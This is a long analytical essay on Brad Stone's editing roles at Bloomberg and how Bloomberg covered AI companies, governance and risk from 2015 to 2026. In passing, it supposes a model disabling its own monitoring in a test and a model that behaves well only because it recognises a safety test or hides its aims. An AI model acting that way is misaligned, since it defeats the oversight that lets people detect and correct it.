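# Brad Stone and Bloomberg's coverage of AI companies and AI risk, 2015 to 2026

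## Brad Stone's two jobs at Bloomberg

Brad Stone is an American journalist and author who has edited Bloomberg Businessweek, the magazine of the financial news and data company Bloomberg, since 24 January 2024. From September 2015 until then, he ran Bloomberg News's global technology team, which covers technology companies, including those that build artificial intelligence. Tom Giles, his deputy from the start, succeeded him as head of the team.

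The two jobs span the years in which AI grew from a specialist subject into one of the biggest stories in business. AI safety, meaning work intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend, also became news in those years. Someone who follows AI only through the business press could easily come to think of safety as a quarrel among executives and investors. It is harder to judge how far Stone is responsible for Bloomberg's coverage than whether the coverage gives that impression, because the influence of an editor at his level is rarely visible in particular articles.

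### From reporter to editor

Stone comes from Cleveland, Ohio, and studied at Columbia University. According to *Brad Stone*, Bloomberg Media's biography of him, he worked in San Francisco as a correspondent for Newsweek and The New York Times before he joined Bloomberg in 2010. Since then he has written more than two dozen Businessweek cover stories on companies such as Apple, Google, Amazon, Facebook and the Chinese internet groups Tencent and Baidu.

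Stone was a senior technology writer at Businessweek when John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, put him in charge of technology coverage worldwide. Micklethwait told the staff in a memo of 22 September 2015, which Roush (2015) reproduced in *Stone named head of Bloomberg's global technology coverage* on Talking Biz News, a trade site that follows business newsrooms. Stone returned to Businessweek a little over eight years later.

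Stone still held the magazine post well into 2026. Roush (2026) reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek hires Beam as senior writer* that Stone, as editor in chief, announced a new writer on 23 April, and the company's biography still listed him as the magazine's editor in September. On 16 November, Micklethwait reorganised much of the newsroom, partly in response to AI. *Bloomberg reorganizes leadership, bringing research and editorial closer*, from Talking Biz News, includes the memo, in which Caroline Gage becomes head of markets, technology, global business and investigations. Her appointment puts a new executive over the technology team but does not indicate a change at Businessweek. Katz (2026) tagged 17 people in a report on the changes, *Bloomberg Overhauls Newsroom Leadership Amid AI Shift*, but not Stone or Giles.

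### What each job controls

Micklethwait wanted Bloomberg to concentrate on six subjects: business, finance, markets, power, economics and technology. In August 2015 he had brought government and economics coverage together, and the new technology group followed the same plan. Stone was to lead it from San Francisco and report to Micklethwait and two other executives, Josh Tyrangiel and Reto Gregori. All the main editors answered to a committee of those three, according to Poynter's *Bloomberg LP reshuffles editorial management*.

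Stone's authority varied from one outlet to the next. In his memo, Micklethwait described Stone as "directing" coverage on the Bloomberg terminal, the subscription service that gives banks and investors market data and news. On the web, television and radio, Stone was only to "help" the executives already in charge. He therefore answered most directly to readers who pay for information about markets, which probably affected which AI stories the team pursued.

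Telecoms, media and entertainment stayed with a separate global business group, and in many places that group and Stone's team shared responsibility for a story. Micklethwait told Stone that the team should hire in Europe and Asia, set up a group in San Francisco to cover venture capital, and get better at finding stories outside Silicon Valley, in places such as Tel Aviv, Odessa and Seoul.

Giles was executive editor for technology, and within a month he was running daily coverage worldwide. Stone's role was broader and less defined, covering direction, hiring, standards and some public appearances. He also co-hosted the annual Bloomberg Technology Summit, where the guests included chief executives and investors his reporters wrote about. By the time Stone left, the team had grown to 80 reporters and editors. Bloomberg Media's *Brad Stone Named Editor of Bloomberg Businessweek* (2024) lists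 artificial intelligence as one of the team's subjects, along with high-tech companies, startups, cyber security and technology trends. The team also had to keep up with news about Apple and Amazon every day.

The Businessweek job is narrower and probably involves more hands-on editing. Stone took over the magazine shortly before it stopped printing weekly. It was founded in 1929, and Bloomberg bought it in 2009. He leads its editorial strategy in print and online, and Businessweek had also added a podcast about Elon Musk and a talk show. The magazine had gone monthly by July 2024, when Nieman Lab published an interview with Stone, *Bloomberg Businessweek's editor believes print remains the ultimate "distraction-free news product"*. In the January announcement, Stone called Businessweek "our counter-programming" to short attention spans and fast news cycles, a home for storytelling and analysis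 that make the reader pause.

A monthly magazine has room for only a few long features, so running one about AI is better evidence of an editor's priorities than a single item in a day's technology news. The evidence is still imperfect, because Businessweek draws on a newsroom of about 2,700 reporters and analysts, and the technology team kept working with it after Stone moved. Heather Harris, Bloomberg News's chief content officer, promised this in the memo that named Giles as Stone's successor, which Talking Biz News published. An AI feature in Stone's magazine may therefore have started with a reporter who works for Giles.

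Neither of Stone's jobs includes Bloomberg Opinion, the section for columnists, which has its own editor. In another memo on Talking Biz News, Micklethwait gave that post to Tim O'Brien after David Shipley had held it for more than 11 years, and he described the section's work as "independent comment". O'Brien also announced the section's hires, including the editor who joined in March 2023, as Roush (2023) reported in *Bloomberg Opinion hires Williams as an editor*. According to Bloomberg Media's *John Micklethwait*, the editor-in-chief oversees news, magazines and opinion, but Stone is not in the line of command for opinion. Bloomberg Opinion columns that warn of runaway AI or mock the warning are therefore not evidence of his editing.

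### The October 2015 memo

Soon after he took over, Stone described his approach to reporting in a memo to the technology staff, which Roush (2015) reproduced in *Bloomberg shuffles tech news beats* on 19 October. Stone wrote that for 20 years his approach had been to tell "deeply-reported stories about the companies and people" who change how others work and live. He said he had most enjoyed digging out closely guarded secrets, writing about a neglected company or a powerful executive, or making a dense subject readable without jargon.

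He wanted the team to work the same way, and he said bluntly that this meant everyone had to improve. Breaking news came first, but reporters also had to find the right moment to step back and explain a fast-changing industry. Some of them had to go back to trusting their own instincts about what deserved coverage. Those instincts mattered for a subject like AI risk, which in 2015 had no earnings dates or product launches to put it on the news schedule, so it would be covered only if someone on the team thought it deserved a story.

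The memo does not mention AI. Stone picked out four events from the first weeks: turmoil at Twitter, a new iPhone, Amazon's ban on rival television devices and Dell's proposed purchase of the data-storage company EMC. Nearly all the assignments he announced were to cover companies or groups of companies: one reporter for Apple; one for Uber, Lyft and Airbnb; another for Salesforce and Dell; and Jack Clark for Google. The main exception was a reporter assigned to technology's effects on media and advertising.

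OpenAI did not yet exist, and few newsrooms had anyone covering AI safety, so this arrangement is not evidence of hostility to the subject. But it probably affects which risks get covered. A reporter assigned to Google will hear about a dangerous system when Google builds it, or when people inside Google fight over it, but no one on such a team is clearly responsible for covering a risk that belongs to the whole technology. The memo's emphasis on secrets could help correct this, because unpublished test results and internal warnings are among the things AI companies guard most closely. The wish to explain dense subjects could also help, if an editor applies it to the technical case for or against catastrophe as well as to company strategy. Judging by the memo alone, Bloomberg would probably cover safety mostly through companies and the people who run them, with an occasional piece on the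 wider subject.

Stone's three books on technology companies follow the same method, presenting a technology through the company that sells it. *The Everything Store* (2013) covers the early years of Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos. *The Upstarts* (2017) is about Uber and Airbnb. *Amazon Unbound* (2021) returns to Amazon after it had become one of the largest and most feared companies in the world.

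### Four kinds of AI story

"Coverage of AI safety" is too vague a phrase to test against a body of journalism, because an article can briefly mention the end of humanity but be mostly about a funding round. Sorting articles by their main question is more useful. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of story | Main question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Business story | Who is winning, earning or spending? | A chatbot company doubles its sales and spends all the new money on chips. |
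| Governance story | Who controls an AI company, and do the checks on it work? | The directors of an AI laboratory learn about a risky launch from the newspapers. |
| Present-harm story | What damage do AI systems already do? | A bank's lending software turns away sound applicants from poor districts. |
| Catastrophic-risk story | Could advanced AI escape human control or cause mass harm, and on what evidence? | A model disables its own monitoring in a test, and researchers dispute what the result means. |

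AI safety can come up in any of these four kinds of story, so it is not a fifth kind. A business story may report that a company lost a customer because safety tests delayed its product. A governance story may follow a safety team that loses its right to block a release. Safety matters in both stories, but a reader may finish either one without learning more about whether the product is dangerous.

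An article can also fit two kinds at once, in which case its main question determines how to classify it. The best guide to that question is usually what the reporter spent most of the article trying to find out. Suppose a company releases a powerful model over the objections of its own researchers. An article that investigates who overruled them, whether the board knew, and whether anyone had the power to stop the launch is a governance story, even if it quotes a researcher who fears for the human race. An article about the same events is a catastrophic-risk story if the reporter gets the researchers' test results, asks outside specialists whether the tests were sound, and tries to establish what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

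Distinguishing governance stories from catastrophic-risk stories needs the most care, because both feature worried experts and powerful companies, and the headline is seldom enough to tell them apart. A governance story can be excellent journalism without taking a view on whether the danger is real, since a board that cannot control its chief executive is news either way. Careful readers will disagree about how to classify some long features under any rule, and labeling those as both kinds is more honest than forcing a choice.

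### What an editor can take credit for

We can't tell whose choices the articles reflect just by sorting them. In his company biography, Micklethwait describes Bloomberg's purpose as being the definitive "chronicle of capitalism". A newsroom with that purpose will produce many business stories about AI under any technology editor, so a high proportion of such stories tells us little about Stone.

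Staff below the head of the group also do most of the work on individual articles. Harris credited Giles with leading the coverage of the crisis at OpenAI. In February 2026 Giles praised Jillian Ward, a managing editor since 2020, for helping to lead the team into AI coverage and for co-editing a Big Take, Bloomberg's label for its most prominent long features (Roush, 2026, *Bloomberg names Ward as exec editor, Frier as ME in tech*). Olivia Solon, who had written and edited on the technology team for four years, spoke of a "firehose of daily edits" when she moved to a reporting post that October (Roush, 2026, *Solon moves to senior reporter role at Bloomberg*). Giles's and Solon's comments date from after Stone's time on the team. But Giles was already running daily coverage in 2015, and the head of an 80-person group cannot have edited more than a small part of what it published.

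Stone's influence is easier to see in memos, hires, the themes of magazine issues and notes that carry his name, though he often shares the credit even there. In April 2026, he and a colleague, Jim Aley, announced the hire of Chris Beam, who joined Businessweek to cover finance, with a brief to write about money, "who has it, where it's flowing". The hire suggests that the magazine wants more of this coverage, but Beam reports to Aley.

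There is little evidence of decisions Stone made alone. One example is a farewell note on Talking Biz News, in which a departing Bloomberg editor thanks him for permission to "trek across China" and learn where global technology was heading. The note suggests that Stone was willing to let a reporter travel far and take time over a large question. But the trip also fits Micklethwait's 2015 instruction to look beyond Silicon Valley, so the idea may not have been Stone's.

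## AI coverage on the technology team, 2015 to January 2024

### Jack Clark and the Google beat

In October 2015, Stone moved Jack Clark, who had worked at Bloomberg for more than a year, to the Google beat. In the memo that Roush reproduced, Stone wrote that Clark would cover Google's "curious transformation into the moonshot-launching Alphabet". Alphabet was Google's new parent company, and the moonshots were its long-range research projects. Clark later left journalism for OpenAI, the lab that would make ChatGPT, and then co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

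The memo does not show that Stone recognized the importance of AI early. Clark was already on the staff when Stone took over, and Stone assigned him to cover a company rather than a technology. Clark later helped start a company that his former team reported on.

The team's approach to AI is clearest in its stories from 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies rushed to compete with it, which gave reporters on company beats a reason to write about AI every week.

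### The people who fear an AI catastrophe

On 7 March 2023, Bloomberg published Ellen Huet's *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* online. The feature, one of the year's most disputed on AI, covers two overlapping communities in the San Francisco Bay Area: rationalists, who try to reason more accurately, and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many people in both groups believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The feature also ran in Businessweek, ten months before Stone became the magazine's editor.

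Huet reported that Open Philanthropy, a charity funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, increased its giving to causes concerned with the long-term future, including AI risk, from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021. She also described how the fear of AI affected some people. Qiaochu Yuan dropped out of a mathematics doctorate at Berkeley once he seriously considered that AI might end humanity within 20 years. Jessica Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger, where her job sometimes involved imagining AI torture. In 2017 she spent three weeks in hospital with delusions, which she attributed partly to that work.

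The most serious part of the feature was about the treatment of women. Huet interviewed eight women, who described sexual harassment and abuse as common in these circles, and five women alleged assault or other sexual misconduct. One said people in the community told her that allegations like hers harmed the advancement of AI safety. If her account is right, some people used the supposed importance of AI safety as a reason to protect the men who worked on it.

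Members replied at length on two online forums. In *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called the feature misleading because it gave no dates for most of the incidents, many of which were years old. In a thread with the same title on LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, a commenter complained that two of the stories seemed to describe one man, whom several rationalist groups had already banned. Others answered that an organiser had still invited him to speak at an online meetup in 2020. Angela Pang, who had told Huet that someone in the community assaulted her, wrote that the Centre for Effective Altruism had done a decent job with her case. She blamed the culture of parts of the rationalist community much more.

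Several commenters objected that Huet had not shown that abuse was more common there than elsewhere. One LessWrong user replied that if 1% of men harass women, a group of 1,000 people that is 10% female has nine harassers and 100 women, while an evenly split group of the same size has five harassers and 500 women. The first group has nine times as many harassers per woman, even though its men behave no worse. A shortage of women could therefore make the communities unusually bad for women, but nobody in either thread produced a measured rate to show that they were. Two women who research AI also disagreed on LessWrong. One had never experienced anything close to misconduct there, and the other had suffered abuse and was appalled by the replies.

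The feature does not fit any of the four kinds of story well. Huet describes harm done by people rather than AI systems, and the communities she covers are not an AI company with a board. She mainly asked how people who believed a catastrophe was coming treated one another. Their conduct is not evidence about whether the catastrophe is likely, but a Businessweek reader new to AI safety would have seen it presented as the obsession of a troubled subculture.

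### Google's launch of Bard

Six weeks later, Bloomberg published *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, an investigation by Julia Love and Davey Alba (2023) into the launch of Google's chatbot, Bard. Love and Alba drew on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers. Insurance Journal reprinted the article on 20 April.

Google had asked employees to try Bard shortly before its public release in March. One tester called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another said its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death.

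Love and Alba traced the decision to launch Bard to December 2022, when Google's leaders declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise. Products would still need to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. In February 2023, an employee begged colleagues not to launch Bard, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google released Bard as an "experiment".

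Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

This story is about governance, mainly who could stop a launch and what happened to those who tried. Love and Alba found that the checks were weak. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions such as research papers, Google Cloud and a few sensitive subjects. Staff responsible for safety said managers had told them not to get in the way.

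The article is less informative about how dangerous Bard was. A few alarming answers do not show how often it gave bad advice or whether ChatGPT was better. Some employees believed Bard was safer than its competitors. Catastrophic risk comes up only briefly, near the end. Love and Alba wrote that Google's management preferred to speak publicly about a hypothetical, uncontrollable technology, which some critics regard as marketing, and said less about harms that could already occur.

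In 2015 Stone had asked the team to uncover closely guarded secrets, and this investigation did. But the bylines are Love's and Alba's, and Stone's role is unknown.

### A test of Stable Diffusion

In June the team tested an AI system itself. Leonardo Nicoletti, a data visualisation reporter, and Dina Bass, a technology reporter, studied Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. They chose it because its underlying model was free and open to inspection, unlike those of its main competitors. They published their findings in a Big Take, Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023).

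The reporters asked for pictures of workers in 14 jobs, seven that usually pay well in the United States and seven that do not. They added the crime-related keywords "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". They collected 300 images for each of the 17 prompts, which gave them 5,100 faces. They calculated the average skin colour of each face and placed it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. They counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. Because software often mistakes women of colour for men, a team of reporters labelled the apparent gender of every face by hand.

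Men outnumbered women by almost three to one, and lighter-skinned men were the majority in every high-paying job. Nicoletti and Bass then compared the images with American statistics.

| Keyword | Stable Diffusion's images | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | About 3% women | 34% women |
| Fast-food worker | 70% darker skin | 70% White |
| Social worker | 68% darker skin | 65% White |
| CEO, lawyer | More than 80% lighter skin | More than 80% White |
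| Inmate | More than 80% darker skin | Less than half people of colour |

The figure for judges is the most reliable because it does not depend on skin tone and the gap is very large. The racial comparisons are rougher. The reporters acknowledged that skin tone is not the same as race, and Bass told the radio programme Marketplace that the model's images came from around the world while the job figures were American (*Is AI more biased than humans?*, 2023).

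The reporters suggested that the five-to-one ratio of darker to lighter inmates might reflect the fact that state prisons hold Black Americans at nearly five times the rate of White Americans. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the rate is per capita and White Americans are a much larger group, so a fivefold difference in rates does not produce five Black prisoners for every White one.

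*Demographic Stereotypes*, a brief that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published in November 2023, reached a similar overall result. It reports substantial biases in both Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's image generator, Dall-E, despite efforts to reduce them. Stability AI, which distributes Stable Diffusion, told Bloomberg that all AI models inherit the biases of their training data. It planned to train models on data from particular countries and cultures but had not yet begun.

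The Big Take is a present-harm story because it is mainly about what an existing system does wrong. Nicoletti and Bass measured the pictures, not their effects on people. The harms they discussed, such as girls concluding that they do not belong in a profession or police using generated faces to identify suspects, were mostly predictions. Even so, the story has the strongest evidence of how an AI system behaves among the team's main stories of 2023, because the reporters counted the results themselves and explained how. The numbers come from one model in 2023 and do not show how current image generators behave.

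Giles praised Jillian Ward for co-editing this Big Take in his 2026 memo, which Roush published. He called the story "groundbreaking" and noted that it had been a finalist for a Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism. The memo concerns promotions under Giles, so Stone's absence from it does not prove that Stone had no part in the project.

### "The board can fire me"

Stone had a more visible role on 22 June 2023, when he co-hosted the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco with Emily Chang, a Bloomberg television host. Bloomberg Live (2023) promised a discussion of the "power – and peril" of new AI services. The guests included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

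Chang asked Altman why people should trust him, according to Analytics India Magazine. He replied that they shouldn't. In remarks collected in Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, he said no one person should have that trust and offered a safeguard: "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Unusually, an unpaid nonprofit board oversaw OpenAI's business and could dismiss its chief executive even if investors objected.

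Altman also said he did not consider GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a catastrophic threat, but he asked how anyone could be sure about a future GPT-9. He said even a small chance of something very bad deserved attention. He wanted companies that trained models above a high capability threshold to go through certification, with outside audits and safety tests.

The remark about the board belongs under governance. Bloomberg's written report of the interview, which ran in the Miami Herald as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ‘most important step yet’*, omits that remark and is harder to classify. It opens with the ways AI could go wrong and mentions a statement on the risk of extinction that Altman and more than 350 others had signed. It also covers OpenAI's $27 billion valuation, its products and its investment from Microsoft. It probably belongs under both catastrophic risk and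 business. On risk, it reports only opinions. Altman thinks the benefits outweigh the costs, while some researchers think talk of doomsday distracts from bias and disinformation. Love and Alba had reported much the same thing as the researchers' objection in April. Neither article examines the technical case for or against a catastrophe.

### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023), which Bloomberg published the same day, cites a person with direct knowledge of a clash over how fast to develop AI, how to sell it and how to reduce its potential harm to the public. Altman's chief opponent was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever had formed a team in July to control future "super intelligent" systems,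 and three months later OpenAI had reduced his responsibilities. The reporters also wrote that similar disagreements had led a group of employees to leave in 2020 and start Anthropic, Clark's company.

The Information, a technology news site, also reported a safety dispute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leadership shakeup could signal a shift in focus*. Bloomberg's clearest exclusive was about Altman's fundraising. Data Center Dynamics' *Before he was fired, OpenAI’s Altman sought billions for AI chip venture* credits Bloomberg with first reporting that he was raising money for a company to compete with the chipmaker Nvidia. A fuller Bloomberg account, published in Fortune as *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), gave the project's code name, Tigris, and listed SoftBank and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund among the investors he had approached.

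Tigris was a business story, but it was also relevant to Altman's dismissal. Bloomberg had reported on the first day that Sutskever and his allies worried Altman's new companies might not be governed the way OpenAI was. A chief executive who builds a second company outside the board's control weakens the safeguard that Altman had praised in June.

Over the weekend, the coverage moved to the negotiations. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023), in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was leading the talks, and that Altman wanted some directors to leave. They gave the conflict between commercial speed and safety one paragraph near the end. This is still a governance story, since the main dispute was over control of the board. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* is closer to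 a business story about three investment firms trying to secure their stakes. OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*.

*OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (8 December 2023) is Bloomberg's best explanation of Altman's firing, and it presents trust as the central problem. Helen Toner, a director, had co-written a research paper that criticised some of OpenAI's safety practices, and in October Altman tried to have her removed from the board. According to people familiar with the matter, he misrepresented directors' views to one another while he lobbied against her. OpenAI said this account "significantly differs" from Altman's memory of the conversations. Directors also feared that they could not supervise Altman if they could not get a clear picture from him.

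That is strong reporting on governance, and it explains why candour mattered to a board whose main duty was safe development. But it leaves out what Toner's paper criticised and which model or safeguard the directors were arguing about. A later book by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal gives an example. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from it, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later discovered that the committee had approved only one.

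Bloomberg's reporters may have been unable to get such details. The investors had good reason to talk, but the directors refused to explain themselves in public, and OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices. Emmett Shear, who briefly took over as chief executive, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific safety disagreement, according to a news report preserved by News Sniffer, an archive of online articles. With so little on the record, a long story about the technical dispute would have been mostly guesswork.

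Giles had led Bloomberg's OpenAI coverage, which Bloomberg submitted for awards, according to Harris's memo on Talking Biz News. The coverage does not appear in SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Awards*, the results of a leading American business-journalism competition. The Information won the breaking-news prize for smaller newsrooms with its coverage of the dismissal.

Stone's clearest personal contribution to the story came afterwards, when he interviewed Altman at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024) reports that when they discussed Altman's earlier remark that the board could fire him, Altman said, "The board did that." When the questions about his dismissal continued, Altman asked whether Stone really wanted to spend the audience's time on "the soap opera" instead of on what artificial general intelligence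 (AGI) would do.

Altman had an obvious interest in changing the subject, and Stone was right to press him, because the events in November had tested the safeguard Altman had recommended. But the complaint had some force, because an audience can hear a lot about a board without learning what the technology might do. Pringle's article is about the dismissal, so it does not show how much of the conversation was about other subjects.

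Altman told Stone that OpenAI would fill its board first and look at its structure later. In October 2025, the company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) and left the nonprofit in control.

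## AI in Businessweek under Stone, 2024 to 2026

Stone spoke to Nieman Lab about his aims for Businessweek in the summer of 2024, as its first monthly issue went on sale. He said that when he began covering Silicon Valley in the 1990s, it "felt like more of a hero story" and the industry's pioneers were more open to the press. He thought people now saw technology leaders as powerful and deserving of "really close and somewhat skeptical scrutiny" because of how they had used their power and consolidated control over the economy.

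Stone did not discuss AI in the interview, but he distrusts technology leaders because they have too much power, and that probably affects how he would approach the subject. An editor with that concern will want to know who controls an AI company and who can overrule its chief executive. Those questions lead to stories about governance, which need not establish whether the company's product is dangerous.

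### What Stone wants from a long story

Stone told Nieman Lab that a long article had to justify its length with "a powerful narrative with well-drawn characters and surprises" and a satisfying ending. His model was the cover story that he and Angelina Rascouet had just written about Bernard Arnault, the 75-year-old head of the luxury group LVMH. It ends with what Stone called a "third-act twist", when readers learn that Arnault has taken a personal stake in one of his biggest rivals and has no plans to retire.

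The founder of an AI company fits this model easily, but a technical dispute about risk usually doesn't. For example, researchers may disagree about whether an AI that behaves well in a safety test is safe or has only recognised that it is being tested. That dispute has no obvious main character and could take years to settle, and an honest article about it might have to conclude that nobody knows the answer. Stone's preferences would therefore tend to favour profiles over technical accounts of risk, though this is an inference from his general remarks and he has not said so himself.

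The monthly schedule probably adds to the effect. Stone said print stories now had to be "a little more evergreen", and a founder's ambitions stay current for longer than test results for a model that its maker may soon replace. But Businessweek publishes online every day and aims for three long features a week, so a timely story about a safety test does not have to wait for the monthly issue.

Subscriptions matter too. Micklethwait had told the newsroom to make turning readers into subscribers its "North Star", and Businessweek was one of Bloomberg's most successful sections at doing it. Stone said this was because people pay for journalism that helps them in their careers or lives. A profile of a chatbot supplier is more obviously useful to a manager choosing between two of them than an argument about whether anyone could control a much more capable system. Stone added that subscriptions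 were "not the be-all and end-all", since some stories matter to the editors even if they sell few. That leaves room for him or a colleague to run unpopular articles about AI risk.

Stone has help finding and choosing stories. Businessweek has only a few dedicated writers, and Stone, who counts himself among them, said most of its stories and ideas came from the wider newsroom. That newsroom includes a group on the technology team that specializes in AI. In an October 2024 memo that Roush (2024) reproduced in *Bloomberg taps reporters to cover TikTok and Meta*, Giles wrote that the team had formed the group in 2023, when Stone still led the team. The group's leader, Seth Fiegerman, supervised three reporters, including Shirin Ghaffary and Rachel Metz.

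Stone also shares decisions about what the magazine covers in most depth. In May 2025 he and his deputy, Mark Milian, hired Julia Rubin from Vox Media to work with the staff on each month's priorities and to commission and edit stories. Their announcement, published in *Bloomberg Businessweek hires Rubin as In Depth editor* (Roush, 2025), gave her starting date as 30 June, so she arrived too late to plan that month's issue on AI.

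### Two Bloomberg stories about catastrophe in 2024

In June 2024, Bloomberg broke the news that Ilya Sutskever, who had opposed Altman in the 2023 board dispute and left OpenAI in May, was starting a company called Safe Superintelligence. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wanted to protect the work from the pressure of selling a complicated product in "a competitive rat race".

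Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", the term internet companies use for moderating content. The comparison shows how bad he thinks a failure would be, but not how to prevent one. Malik (2024), a technology writer and investor, complained in *OpenAI Co-Founder Launches New Startup* that Bloomberg had few details about what the company would do or how. GZERO Media asked instead whether a system that spared humanity but repeated racial bias, made up answers or deceived its users would still count as safe.

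The second criticism applies more to Sutskever's definition than to Bloomberg's reporting. Malik's is harder to answer, although the new company may have had little to disclose. Interviewing the founder was a reasonable way to report the launch, but the interview gave readers only his opinion and an analogy about the danger itself. Neither Malik nor GZERO Media mentions Businessweek, so the interview is better evidence of how Bloomberg covered Sutskever than of what Stone wanted in the magazine.

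Bloomberg's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) is much more clearly a story about catastrophic risk. It opens with Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carrying a small black box onto the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and an AI chatbot had given him the recipe.

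The visit took place in April 2023. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, a podcast episode with the healthcare reporter Riley Griffin, describes it as a stunt that alerted officials to the danger. It is limited as evidence because Casagrande already had the training to tell a workable recipe from a useless one, and he had collected the ingredients without making a virus from them. To find out how much a chatbot adds to the danger, researchers would need to compare how far beginners with a chatbot and beginners with only a search engine get with the laboratory work.

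Bloomberg presented the story as a Big Take, and it is unclear whether it also ran in Businessweek. It still shows that a story about catastrophic risk can have the strong character and surprise that Stone asks for. His preferences may therefore have more effect on which dangers get a long feature than on whether any do. A writer can open vividly with a man and a box of test tubes, but has much less to describe when the danger is a model that might be hiding its aims.

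The story also came from outside the technology team. Griffin was covering health care from Washington when she reported it. Giles later praised her work on "AI bioweaponry" in the memo announcing that she would join his team to cover Meta. This is only one case, but it fits a weakness in Stone's 2015 assignments, which left no one clearly responsible for risks that extend beyond a single company.

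### The June 2025 AI issue

The June 2025 issue is the best evidence of Stone's approach to AI at the magazine. In a signed note introducing it to newsletter subscribers, he wrote that the issue was about the accelerating pace of change in AI. He thought the technology could "scramble the balance of power" among companies as well as countries, and alter people's jobs and daily lives.

Stone began with an argument from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that most people fail to notice how fast AI is improving because they lack the specialist knowledge to judge it. Anyone who speaks a language could see in 2022 that ChatGPT was a big advance, but far fewer people could tell that AI had gone from high-school algebra to advanced calculus in a few years, or that it had learned to read sheet music and understand music theory. The argument is a good reason to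 distrust casual impressions of progress, though Stone supported it only with examples, not measurements.

The note ended by quoting Tegmark again. He took comfort in the human instinct for self-preservation, which he expected to prevail eventually. He said business leaders and politicians who favour AI don't want a system "that will overthrow the government" any more than they want "plutonium to be legalized". But he still worried that AI was accelerating without most people seeing it, and that nobody could yet imagine its consequences for society and the economy.

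The comparison with plutonium is less reassuring than Tegmark makes it sound. Everyone agrees that plutonium is dangerous, but experts disagree about which AI systems would be, so a company could build a dangerous one by mistake. Competition makes that mistake more likely, and in the same note Stone described American companies as determined not to let the West lose its lead to China. Self-preservation will help only if developers recognise the danger in time and are willing to fall behind their rivals. Stone did not ask whether this race made Tegmark's hope less realistic.

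He also introduced Tegmark only as a physics professor. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Readers would have understood Tegmark's warning better if they had known he campaigns on the subject.

A list of the issue's main stories appeared below the note. Five were about AI and can be roughly classified from their headlines and summaries.

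| Subject | Focus | Kind of story |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, a Chinese AI startup | Its founder threatens American dominance despite Washington's attempts to slow China's industry | Business |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella deals with nervous customers and a volatile partnership with OpenAI | Business |
| Stargate | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build a huge data centre in Texas | Business |
| Jobs | Workers in several industries describe how they are adapting to AI | Mainly business |
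| The search for alien life | A Harvard project uses AI to search faster, and the Pentagon is watching | None of the four |

Businessweek put DeepSeek on the cover. The company had surprised analysts in January with R1, a model that seemed to rival American products even though DeepSeek had raised far less money and reportedly used weaker chips. A post promoting the article, Bloomberg's *The "Tech Madman" founder threatening US dominance in the AI race*, also emphasizes the contest between the two countries, and the danger in its headline is that America might lose. The story fits Stone's idea of a good feature because it has an enigmatic founder, Liang Wenfeng, and an unexpected success.

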